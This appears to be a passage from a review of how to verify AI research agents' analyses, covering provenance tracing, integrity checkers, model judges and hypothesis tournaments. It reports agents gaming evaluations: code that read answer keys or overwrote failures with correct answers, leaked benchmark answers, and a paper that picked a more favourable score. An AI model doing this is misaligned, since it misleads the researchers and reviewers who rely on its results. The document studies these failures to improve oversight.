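The easiest way to guard against a boundary error is to count patients before anyone fits a model. For the quenorin study, a person or a separate program could calculate how many of the 600 patients should remain after each exclusion and write those numbers into the plan. The orchestrator would then stop the run if the analyst's counts differed. The plan should also specify how to handle patients exactly on a boundary, such as those who started the drug on the day of diagnosis. A similar check on the number of rows would have caught the inflated concordance in the eye study.

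*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a two-agent design with such checks. The first agent writes and runs a database query. Software then checks that the query used the right patients and columns, that denominators are present, and that the arithmetic, units and ranges are sound. The second agent, a model from a different company, reviews the result against clinical rules written in advance. It can ask for one new query but cannot supply a number of its own, so it cannot replace a wrong figure with an invented one.

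Code can select the wrong patients and still return the expected number of them. If it wrongly drops ten patients and wrongly keeps ten others, the count still matches, so comparing lists of patient identifiers is safer.

### Testing the code on data with a known answer

Simulated data can reveal errors that counting can't. Suppose we create patients for whom quenorin does nothing, so that everyone dies at a rate of 2 per 100 months. A hundred of them start the drug ten months after diagnosis and live for another 50 months on average. The correct rate for time on the drug is

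100 deaths ÷ 5,000 months = 2.0 per 100 months

The faulty code also counts the ten months before each patient's first prescription:

100 deaths ÷ 6,000 months ≈ 1.67 per 100 months

Compared with the true death rate of 2.0 among patients who never take the drug, this gives a ratio of about 0.83. The result suggests that the drug helps, but the error is obvious because we know the drug has no effect and the ratio should be 1.

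The test works only if the simulated data contain the feature that triggers the mistake. If every simulated patient started quenorin on the day of diagnosis, the faulty code would give the right answer. An agent that doesn't account for delayed prescriptions in the analysis may also omit them from the test, so someone else should design the simulation. The data-to-paper system builds safeguards into the coding step.

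### Checking the model's assumptions

The standard survival model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. If quenorin helped in the first year and did harm later, a single ratio would hide both effects. Statisticians have routine tests for this, but in the eye study the agent never ran one on its own, and only one run mentioned the assumption. When Wu and colleagues later asked explicitly for diagnostic tests, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs, and in two runs it also corrected violations unprompted.

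The plan should therefore include the tests. It should also specify what to do when a test fails, because models on GeneBench-Pro often detected a problem without acting on it. For example, the plan could call for separate hazard ratios for the first year and for later years.

### Independent reprogramming

Drug companies have long dealt with silent errors by having a second programmer program the analysis again from the written plan, without seeing the first programmer's code. The two then compare results. The trial materials that Yan used as a reference had gone through this kind of review. Agents make a second program much cheaper, but none of these studies directly tests whether two agents working this way catch each other's mistakes.

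The eye study gives an indication, because eight completed runs worked independently from the same supplied plan. In 16 of the 28 possible pairs, the hazard ratios differ by more than 0.16, so a comparison would have flagged a problem. This is encouraging, but all eight programs wrongly included the injection count in their statistical models. In six pairs, both hazard ratios were close to the published value, so the comparison would have passed two programs with the same fault. Using a language model that tends to write different code for the second program might help, as might comparing the formulas as well as the results.

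Reprogramming also cannot detect a mistake in the plan, because both programs follow the same plan. This is a particular risk when an agent writes the plan. In Yan's test, a language model wrote specifications for deriving each variable in a trial's datasets. It got 72.1% right overall, more than 96% in simple datasets but less than 55% in complex ones. A statistician should approve the plan before either agent starts coding.

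### Comparing tables with one another

The tables in a finished report can also be inconsistent. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, which checks clinical-trial tables for errors such as a percentage that doesn't match its denominator. A language model works out what each row means, and ordinary code alone does the arithmetic and determines whether a number is wrong.

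Researchers tested PROVE on ten simulated cancer trials, each with 15 planted errors. When the tables used the expected wording, ordinary code alone found every error. When the researchers reworded the labels, it found only 53% to 59%, depending on how it matched the labels. With ChatGPT 5.2 interpreting the labels, the share rose to 99.3%, with no false alarms.

Seven biostatisticians who each reviewed one trial found 46.7% of the errors on average, and about half of the problems they flagged were not planted errors. But they had only 15 minutes to an hour, far less than a real review would take. PROVE also had an advantage because it had rules for every type of planted error. It would detect the mismatch if the quenorin report gave 600 patients in one table and 540 in another, but it would not flag a hazard ratio of 0.81 that appeared consistently throughout.

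### Reviewers that read and reviewers that run code

The largest experiment on agents reviewing one another's research suggests that access to the code matters a great deal. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, from November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues ran 936 agents in 35 laboratories for twelve weeks. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed them and founded a journal. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments studied small language models, so the results are about machine learning, not medicine.

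Reviewers that read only the text were poor at telling sound papers from flawed ones. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that they found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their sensitivity was therefore 0.69 and their specificity 0.375. The sum of the two minus one is 0.06, where 0 would mean that the verdicts carried no information. The corrected versions described the limitation, but the reviewers could not distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

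Reading the code worked better, at least in a few cases. When the panel of reviewers ran out of funds, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. All three had produced real output. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

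Another editor turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). If a team had accepted every major criticism, about half of the conclusions it rejected would have survived the test. In the quenorin study, a reviewer who suspects immortal time bias should have the analysis rerun, counting time on the drug from the first prescription.

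Rerunning or recomputing an analysis is a weaker test. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, about 2,000 per study. When auditing agents recalculated main findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the papers reported their outputs accurately, but an audit that starts from saved output doesn't check the steps that produced it.

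Agents built on the same models also shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science, reports that on a protein-design team, a separate reviewing agent helped but sometimes made the same assumptions as the other agents.

Correct numbers did not prevent wrong conclusions either. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small quenorin study with an uncertain result, for example, would not show that the drug is useless. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and interpreted the graph as a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself. Rerunning the plotting code would not have exposed the mistake, because it would have produced the same graph.

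## Can each reported number be traced to the analysis that produced it?

Software can trace most numbers if the system records their sources as it works, but tracing them afterwards is much harder. In a test from October 2026, an automatic checker could confirm the source of only about a quarter of the numbers in papers by AI agents. Most of the numbers that lacked support were real results the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, so searching the agent's files for them would usually turn them up.

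### Five links behind one number

A number's provenance is the recorded chain from the sentence that reports it back to the data. For the hazard ratio of 0.81 in the quenorin report, this chain has five links.

| Link | What the system records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | A fingerprint of the file with the 600 patients | Someone corrects a date of death, and nobody can tell which version gave 0.81. |
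| Script | The exact version of the analysis code | The agent edits the code after the run, and the saved code no longer gives 0.81. |
| Run | An identifier, the time and the settings | The draft uses a test run from before the exclusions. |
| Output cell | The file, row and column that hold the number | The writer copies the value for women as the value for all patients. |
| Sentence | A link from the number in the text to that cell | A later rewrite changes what the number describes. |

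The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash.

A report can make a false claim using a correctly computed number. Suppose the analyst's folder holds a hazard ratio for death of 0.81 for all patients, 0.69 for women, and 0.77 from a test run that included patients who should have been excluded. If the report gives 0.69 as the result for all patients, the claim is wrong even though the right code produced that number from the right data, because it applies only to women.

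*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers by five research systems and found a mismatched score in a paper by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2. The paper reported a score of 25.39, but the solution it presented had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a separate run that tested the effect of changing one component. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries of every stage of the work and picked the more favourable score.

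A log of every model call would contain both scores but wouldn't show which one the sentence should use. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, therefore propose storing each claim in its own record, linked to the evidence, the exact value used and any verifier's verdict. Teams could export these records to existing standards such as W3C PROV, which describes how one item derives from another, and RO-Crate, which packages research files. The paper does not measure how many errors this format would catch.

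People also lose the link between a number and the analysis that produced it. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) traced 26 values that researchers in a materials laboratory had typed in by hand. Thirteen matched what software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. For one coating, the notebook gave a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while the file gave 8.97. Nothing in the notebook showed whether the file, the software or the choice of measurement had changed. The redesigned notebook stores the source file and software version with every value, and regularly rereads the files to detect differences. These checks found no differences in two later studies recorded by agents.

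### data-to-paper

Data-to-paper was an early system that built the whole chain. Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony described it in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (*NEJM AI*, December 2024). Given a dataset and a written description of it, language model agents work through 17 steps, including exploring the data, choosing a hypothesis, planning the test, writing the code, designing tables and writing each section of the paper.

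Each step is a separate conversation in which the model receives a role, a task and only the earlier outputs that the designers chose for that step. This keeps irrelevant material out of the prompt and limits the possible sources of any number in the model's answer. Rule-based software checks the result first and reports any faults to the model. In some steps, a second model then reviews the work, and a person can add comments after that.

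The coding step has the most safeguards. Software inspects the code before it runs, catches errors during the run and checks the output afterwards. Technion's *AI Science* page, from the laboratory that built data-to-paper, adds that the system replaces parts of standard statistical packages with versions that guard against common coding errors.

In the finished paper, a reader can click on a number to trace it to a table, then to the output file behind the table, and finally to the lines of code that produced the file. If the text has converted a value, the link leads first to a note with the formula.

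Ifargan and colleagues ran the system without human help on five datasets and checked the papers by hand.

| Task | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find associations in a health survey with 253,680 responses | 5 | 8 of 10 papers without major errors, together with the next task |
| Find patterns in Twitter contacts among members of the US Congress | 5 | See above |
| Analyse coronavirus infections in healthcare workers | 4 | Major errors in handling the data |
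| Reproduce a study of a policy change in newborn intensive care | 10 | All analyses correct, errors of interpretation in 2 |
| Reproduce a study predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube | 10 | 90% wrong |
| The same study with fewer prediction models to compare | 2 sets of 10 | 10% to 20% wrong |

Ifargan and colleagues conclude that the system produces papers without major errors in 80% to 90% of simple cases. Each figure is based on about ten papers that the team graded itself, so the true rates could be quite different. On the infection data, the system merged two files incorrectly or distorted the time intervals. It produced a sound paper after a person gave it about 15 short comments, and brief comments also fixed the breathing-tube study.

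The case studies show little about whether tracing reduces errors. In the first ten papers, every table matched the output of the code, even in the two papers that failed. The errors were a misinterpretation of a sound analysis in one paper and an unsound analysis in the other. Clickable links would have helped a person find the faulty code, but would not have corrected it. Ifargan and colleagues added the links later, so most of the papers they graded don't have them.

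The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4, and Llama 2 models made too many mistakes to finish. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems.

### Recording the source while writing

A later system, *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, sorted by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. A separate program then compares each number in the draft with the registered values for the same condition. It rejects the draft if a number in the abstract or results has no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

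ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built at Google, makes the writing model tag each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log. Software then checks whether the number on that line is within 5% of the number in the sentence. In 15 papers written with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 627 of 639 numbers (98%) passed.

A tolerance of 5% would be too loose for a clinical paper. If the upper limit of a hazard ratio's confidence interval is 1.02 in the log, the text could give it as 0.98 and pass, which would make an inconclusive result look statistically significant. The check also depends on the writing model tagging the correct line of the log. If the model tags a sentence about all patients with the line for women and uses the number from that line, the sentence passes.

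Meng and colleagues also reran each paper's code in their audit. They confirmed the main score in all 12 ScientistOne papers they could test, but in only 5 of 12 AutoResearchClaw papers. Causes of the failures included missing program files, a modified scoring program and random variation between runs. A registry cannot reveal such problems, because it records what a run produced, not whether the submitted code will produce it again. The audit covered research tasks in computer systems, and the team that ran it also built the winning system and adapted the competing systems to the tasks.

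*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes MedSci Skills, which compares a clinical paper's source data, analysis output and text, and stops the work if they disagree. It also stores hashes of the data and result tables. In three demonstration papers on public medical datasets, 54% of 136 numerical claims exactly matched a value in a protected table, 35% were rounded or derived from one, and 10% had no match.

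MedSci Skills detected all 27 errors that the team planted in the papers, while a language model reviewer found 11. But 14 of the 27 were faults of style or coding practice, such as overused dashes. Only three were classed as numerical errors, and the model found two of those. The developers had also written the checks with these kinds of error in mind.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces conclusions as well as numbers. As the agent works, it builds a graph that links the raw data to the variables in its code, those variables to statements in words, and those statements to conclusions. The agent can attach a statement only to a variable that exists, so it cannot cite a result that it never computed. It can still describe the variable wrongly, for example by labelling the hazard ratio for the tumour's return as the one for death. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check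 ensures a statement can be traced to its source, not that it is true. The graph does record which statements each conclusion rests on, which a reviewer needs to know to judge the kind of synthesis at which Kosmos was weakest.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most agents don't keep such records, so someone has to reconstruct the links between numbers and analyses from the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this for papers from *Into the Unknown*, in which only 21 of 135 papers passed a model judge's integrity check. They first re-analysed all 540 of the judge's gradings. The judge gave a failing grade on 52% of the items that compared the described method with the code, and on 38% of the items that checked whether numbers could be traced.

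Annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The annotators traced 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files.

Misattribution therefore accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The sample had a larger share of easily traced numbers than a typical paper. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source.

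One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Some papers presented the result of a single run as the average of three. In one case, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a log entry showing that a step took 1.57 seconds.

Automatically searching an agent's files for a reported number is a poor way to check it, because the files can hold so many values that almost any number will turn up somewhere. This test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, and 88% of numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by changing the last digits.

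Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that software insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files, so that the agent never retypes them. This would prevent copying errors, but the agent could still choose the wrong cell.

### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the sentence describes. It uses no language model and works in five steps.

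1. It extracts each number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It also takes the 160 characters around the number or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It lists every number in the agent's result files and logs, together with labels such as the column heading and file name. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
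3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number, and ignores large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the labels of each matching entry fit the words around the number, and keeps the best score.
5. It repeats the search with up to ten nearby decoy values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. The researchers fixed this threshold before anyone labelled a number, so they could not adjust it to suit the labels. The score is

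score = shared words ÷ √(words in either text × words around the number)

Suppose the quenorin draft gives the hazard ratio for death as 0.81. The context, without small words, is "hazard", "ratio" and "death". If the output file labels the value "death hazard ratio", all three words match and the score is 3 ÷ √(3 × 3) = 1.

Suppose the draft wrongly gives 0.74, which the file labels "relapse hazard ratio". Two words match, and the two texts contain four different words between them, so the score is 2 ÷ √(4 × 3) ≈ 0.58, far above the threshold. The decoys include 0.80 and 0.82 but not 0.81, so they would not help, and the checker would certify the wrong number.

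Real contexts are longer and score lower. In an example from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a correctly traced number scored 0.38. But the calculation suggests that the checker is weak when a study has several outcomes with similar names, as most clinical studies do, because it checks only entries with the reported value. It would catch this error if it also searched for the entry whose label best fits the sentence and compared that entry's value with the draft.

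The two tests guard against different errors. Among the labelled numbers, the context score increased the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not increase this share further, but with it the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9%, which would matter if an agent invented a number.

### What happens to 200 numbers

Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In papers that the researchers had kept aside until the checker was finished, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. However, the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper.

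For a report with 200 numerical results, this gives

certified: 200 × 0.23 = 46

certified wrongly: 46 × (7 ÷ 85) ≈ 4

left for people: 200 − 46 = 154

Most of the 154 uncertified numbers are probably traceable. In the two labelled samples, 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable, which would be about 88 to 111 of the 154. A team that deleted every uncertified number would lose more traceable results than untraceable ones. The checker often fails to certify a traceable number because the sentence contains several numbers, or because another entry with the same value has a better-fitting label.

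Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a model verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the labelling instructions, each number's context and the three best-matching entries. The table covers 129 results that they had not used to tune any method, and 94 of these were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100% |
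| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The model found nearly every traceable number, and its acceptances were correct about as often as the checker's. But because it accepted many more numbers, it also accepted more unsupported ones. Of the 53 unsupported results among the 211 labelled, the model accepted 19 and the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, and the model rejected all six numbers that had no source.

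The two methods work better together. Of the numbers both methods accepted, 51 of 52 were traceable, compared with 40 of 50 that only the model accepted. A team could therefore rely on numbers that pass both checks and have people review the rest, starting with those the model rejects.

### Do some agents report more traceable numbers?

The checker could process 99 of the papers, which contain 14,577 numbers in total. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% in those by each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra average is based on only four papers.

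Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because the judge and the checker disagree about it. In the papers the checker processed, the agent passed about 93% of the judge's integrity items, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three items on number tracing to each paper, so it may have checked mainly headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have too few labels for this agent to test it.

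They attribute the gap between agents to how traceable the numbers are rather than to how easily the checker can read the files. Their evidence is that the checker certified about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. This comparison is weak because they drew about 40% of the labelled numbers from those the checker had already certified, which pushes the share toward the same value for every agent. Clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files could still explain part of the gap.

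### A different judge passes twice as many papers

A model judge can check far more than numbers, but its verdicts depend on which model is used. Of the 30 papers that both judges graded, GPT-6 Astra passed six. The second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed five of those six and seven others, for a total of 12.

If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, the second judge would pass about 51 of them, or 38%, compared with the official 16%. This is a rough projection from a small sample, but the reported 84% failure rate on integrity still depends on the judge as well as the papers. We can't tell which judge is closer to the truth, because no expert reviewed the 438 items on which they disagreed.

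Comparisons between agents seem more reliable than absolute rates. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those built on open models last. The second judge, also made by Anthropic, was more lenient than the first, especially toward Anthropic's agents. It failed them on 8.6 percentage points fewer items, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open models. The larger gap for Anthropic's agents could be favouritism, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. The two judges also ran in different software, which could have affected their verdicts.

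*FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research agents, found a similar problem when GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers. GPT-5.2 was the stricter judge in 14 of the 18 comparisons with a significant difference, and the paper warns against comparing absolute scores from different judges. A research team that tracks its integrity rate should therefore keep the same judge, and regrade a sample of old reports if it switches.

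### A traceable number from a bad analysis

Provenance shows where a number came from, but not whether the analysis was sound. The hazard ratio of 0.81 could be traced through all five links, from the patient file to the sentence, even if the script miscounts time on the drug.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 96 machine-learning code repositories that research agents had produced, each with a report. Rerunning the code gave the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in 8 of those 33 the code did not match the report. In one of the 96 repositories, the report credited an improvement in estimating treatment effects to one technique, while the code used another.

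Their auditing system, ReAgent, runs on GPT-5.4 and reads the code as well as running it. Reading the code exposed seven of the eight mismatches, which rerunning alone would have missed. ReAgent also raised many false alarms. The published accuracy figures imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 repositories for mismatches and that 23 of those had one.

Even this comparison would not reveal the error in the quenorin study if the methods section accurately described the faulty method, for example by stating that the analysis counts time on the drug from diagnosis. A statistician would still have to recognise that the method is wrong, although the recorded chain would lead them directly to the line of code that counts the months.

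## How are new hypotheses tested when no reference holds the answer?

A new hypothesis needs a new experiment or analysis, because no database or paper holds the answer yet. Researchers tested eight leukaemia drugs that Google's Co-Scientist suggested, and four reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Agents can also rank hypotheses, but their rankings agree only weakly with expert opinion and do not replace a test. The statistical method POPPER can keep false positives close to a chosen limit if the agents run valid and relevant tests.

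### Conjectures and findings

"Quenorin may lengthen survival in colon cancer" is a conjecture made without claiming any evidence, so it isn't a hallucination even if it turns out to be false. Stating "Quenorin lengthens survival" when no analysis supports it is a hallucination, even if a later trial confirms it, because the wording presents the effect as a finding.

In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) reports that the computational biologist Thomas Burger makes a similar distinction. If a model picks drugs for a laboratory test, a mistake wastes money or loses a good candidate, but the test can still expose it. When a model fills in missing measurements, however, any effect it invents becomes part of the evidence, and researchers may mistake it for a discovery.

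A writing agent can accidentally present a hypothesis as a finding by dropping the word "may". To prevent this, a system could store the status of each hypothesis in a separate field that only a test result can change.

A database lookup can show that a conjecture contradicts established facts, or that someone has already tested it, but it can't confirm a new idea.

### How Co-Scientist and Robin choose what to test

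*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini models, that turns a scientist's goal into a ranked list of hypotheses. A generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them using web search. A ranking agent then compares them in a tournament of paired matches. An evolution agent revises them, and the cycle repeats using feedback from earlier rounds. The scientist can add ideas or comments at any point. In tests of individual components, giving the reflection agent search tools prevented hypotheses that looked novel but were implausible.

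Robin, the predecessor of Kosmos, also analyses the results of experiments (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025 preprint). A user names a disease, and a literature agent called Crow answers general questions about it. Robin then proposes ten possible causes, each with a cell experiment for testing drugs against it. A model judge compares these proposals in pairs to choose one.

For the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, Robin proposed finding drugs that increase phagocytosis, the process by which cells that support the retina engulf and digest debris. It listed 30 existing drugs, a second literature agent wrote a report on each, and the judge ranked them. People ran the experiments and uploaded the data to Finch, an agent that writes analysis code. Robin used the results to propose more drugs.

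Robin began as an agent that chose its own next step, but it almost always called its tools in the same order, so the developers switched it to a fixed workflow.

### Results from the laboratory

The table shows what researchers tested and what they found.

| Task | Tested | Result | Cells and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs, chosen with expert guidance | 5 drugs | 3 reduced cell survival | 4 leukaemia cell lines and 1 other cell line |
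| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 drugs | 1 reduced cell survival | The same cell lines for the successful drug |
| Co-Scientist: drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 combinations | Mostly stronger together in one cell line, mixed in the other | 2 leukaemia cell lines |
| Co-Scientist: targets for treating liver scarring | 3 targets | Drugs against 2 reduced scarring without harming cells | Miniature liver tissue grown from human cells |
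| Robin: first round | 5 treatments | Y-27632 increased phagocytosis | Retinal cells given only the solvent, DMSO |
| Robin: second round | 10 drugs | Ripasudil had the largest effect | Retinal cells given only the solvent, DMSO |

Gottweis and colleagues write in a figure caption that laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, but their results contradict this. Two of the first five drugs did not show the effect, and neither did two of the three drugs with no earlier evidence.

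KIRA6, the one drug of the three that succeeded, also gave a mixed result. The table below shows the concentration that halved cell survival, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

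A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. KIRA6 did this clearly in one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, and only slightly in another, NOMO-1. The other two leukaemia lines survived doses that killed half of the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. That explanation came after the results and rests largely on one cell line, so it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

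These success rates don't measure how well the tournament picks drugs, because experts chose what to test. Oncologists chose the first five drugs to test from the 30 that Co-Scientist ranked highest. To find out whether the ranking helped, researchers would also have to test lower-ranked drugs, or drugs that oncologists had chosen without the ranking.

The size of the effect in Robin's main result depends on the analysis. Finch's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with DMSO, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found that the drug worked, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than four. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the results, but the runs could all share a mistake.

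The doses also make it hard to say that ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues generally used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

These experiments used a standard laboratory cell line, with fluorescent beads in place of the debris that retinal cells normally engulf. A 2026 update to the announcement *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published version adds validation in cells taken directly from human tissue. No patient with dry macular degeneration has received ripasudil in this work, and Nature Asia notes that Robin's proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

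### How new were the ideas?

Ghareeb and colleagues state that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but the idea was close to existing work. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, for the wet form of the disease. Robin had also found a paper showing that Y-27632, another ROCK inhibitor, increased phagocytosis in human retinal cells. An earlier study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had tested ripasudil on the same type of cell and linked inflammation in those cells to macular degeneration. Because that study concerned inflammation, it does not refute the claim of novelty, but it makes the advance over earlier work look smaller.

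Some readers called Robin's proposed treatment for blindness obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, took the comment as a sign that people found the idea believable. The developers agreed that it was not a bold leap like those AI has made in Go. The Doctor Penguin newsletter's *Week 267* describes Robin's targets as low-hanging fruit that experts may miss because knowledge is split between fields. Finding them could still be valuable to patients.

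Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs were not all new either. Binimetinib, the most potent of the first five, had already performed poorly on its own in a trial of heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a RAS mutation. Gottweis and colleagues present Co-Scientist's idea as different because it was to use the drug as an early treatment. But later in the same paper, they report that the system "successfully identified" frail, heavily treated patients as a good group for binimetinib. No experiment tested that suggestion, and these patients resemble those in the earlier trial. For KIRA6, Co-Scientist's output included the fact that researchers had already studied the drug's target in leukaemia, and rated the idea as moderately novel.

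In another test, Co-Scientist proposed how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct idea it could not look up, but it is only one case, and the group chose a question it already knew had an answer.

### Why winning a tournament is not evidence of truth

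Co-Scientist rates the hypotheses in its tournament with Elo, the chess rating system. A hypothesis gains points when the ranking agent picks it over another, and gains more if the other is highly rated. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons.

A match in this tournament shows only which hypothesis a model preferred, whereas a chess game shows who played better. If the model has been given many papers suggesting that diabetes drugs slow tumours, "Quenorin lengthens survival" could beat every rival whether or not it is true. A thousand more comparisons would measure the model's preference more precisely without adding any information about patients.

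Co-Scientist's own evaluation shows how much the choice of judge matters. Across 203 research goals, its Elo ratings rose as it spent more time on a problem, and four models from Google and OpenAI ranked its output above that of single models. But when experts ranked four systems on 11 research goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of only 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would average 2.5. With so few goals, such a small lead could easily be chance.

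Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison between model judges and scientists in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated some of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

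Bao and colleagues asked three models, including o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated almost everything as fairly good. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

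The models also favoured other models' ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated model-written hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty on average, and the preprint authors' hypotheses 4.36. A tournament that uses such a judge could eliminate a person's better idea.

The models did somewhat better when they compared hypotheses in pairs, as in a tournament, than when they scored them one at a time. They agreed with the scientists on 53% to 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, the models' choices changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question without changing its meaning. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) adds that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and conventional ideas.

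In other studies, agreement between model judges and experts varies with the judge and the task. In *HypER* (2025), a model and experts rated 15 hypotheses, and their feasibility rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Robin's judge agreed with experts much more closely. On average, 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about three expected by chance. But experts' choices had also shaped the judge's instructions, which may explain some of this agreement. The judge repeated its own choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for experts, so it was more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

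Training on expert opinion seems to help. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. In 67% of pairs, the biology version correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would consider more likely to be true. As a rough comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on 61% of pairs.

Even a perfect match with the scientists would only reproduce their opinions, since nobody tested the hypotheses. The scientists also knew that a model had written the hypotheses and were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own. The survey tested general-purpose models that wrote hypotheses in a single attempt, so it doesn't show how well Co-Scientist's repeated revision works. A laboratory can reasonably use a ranking to decide what to test first, but the ranking should not change a hypothesis's status from "untested" to "supported".

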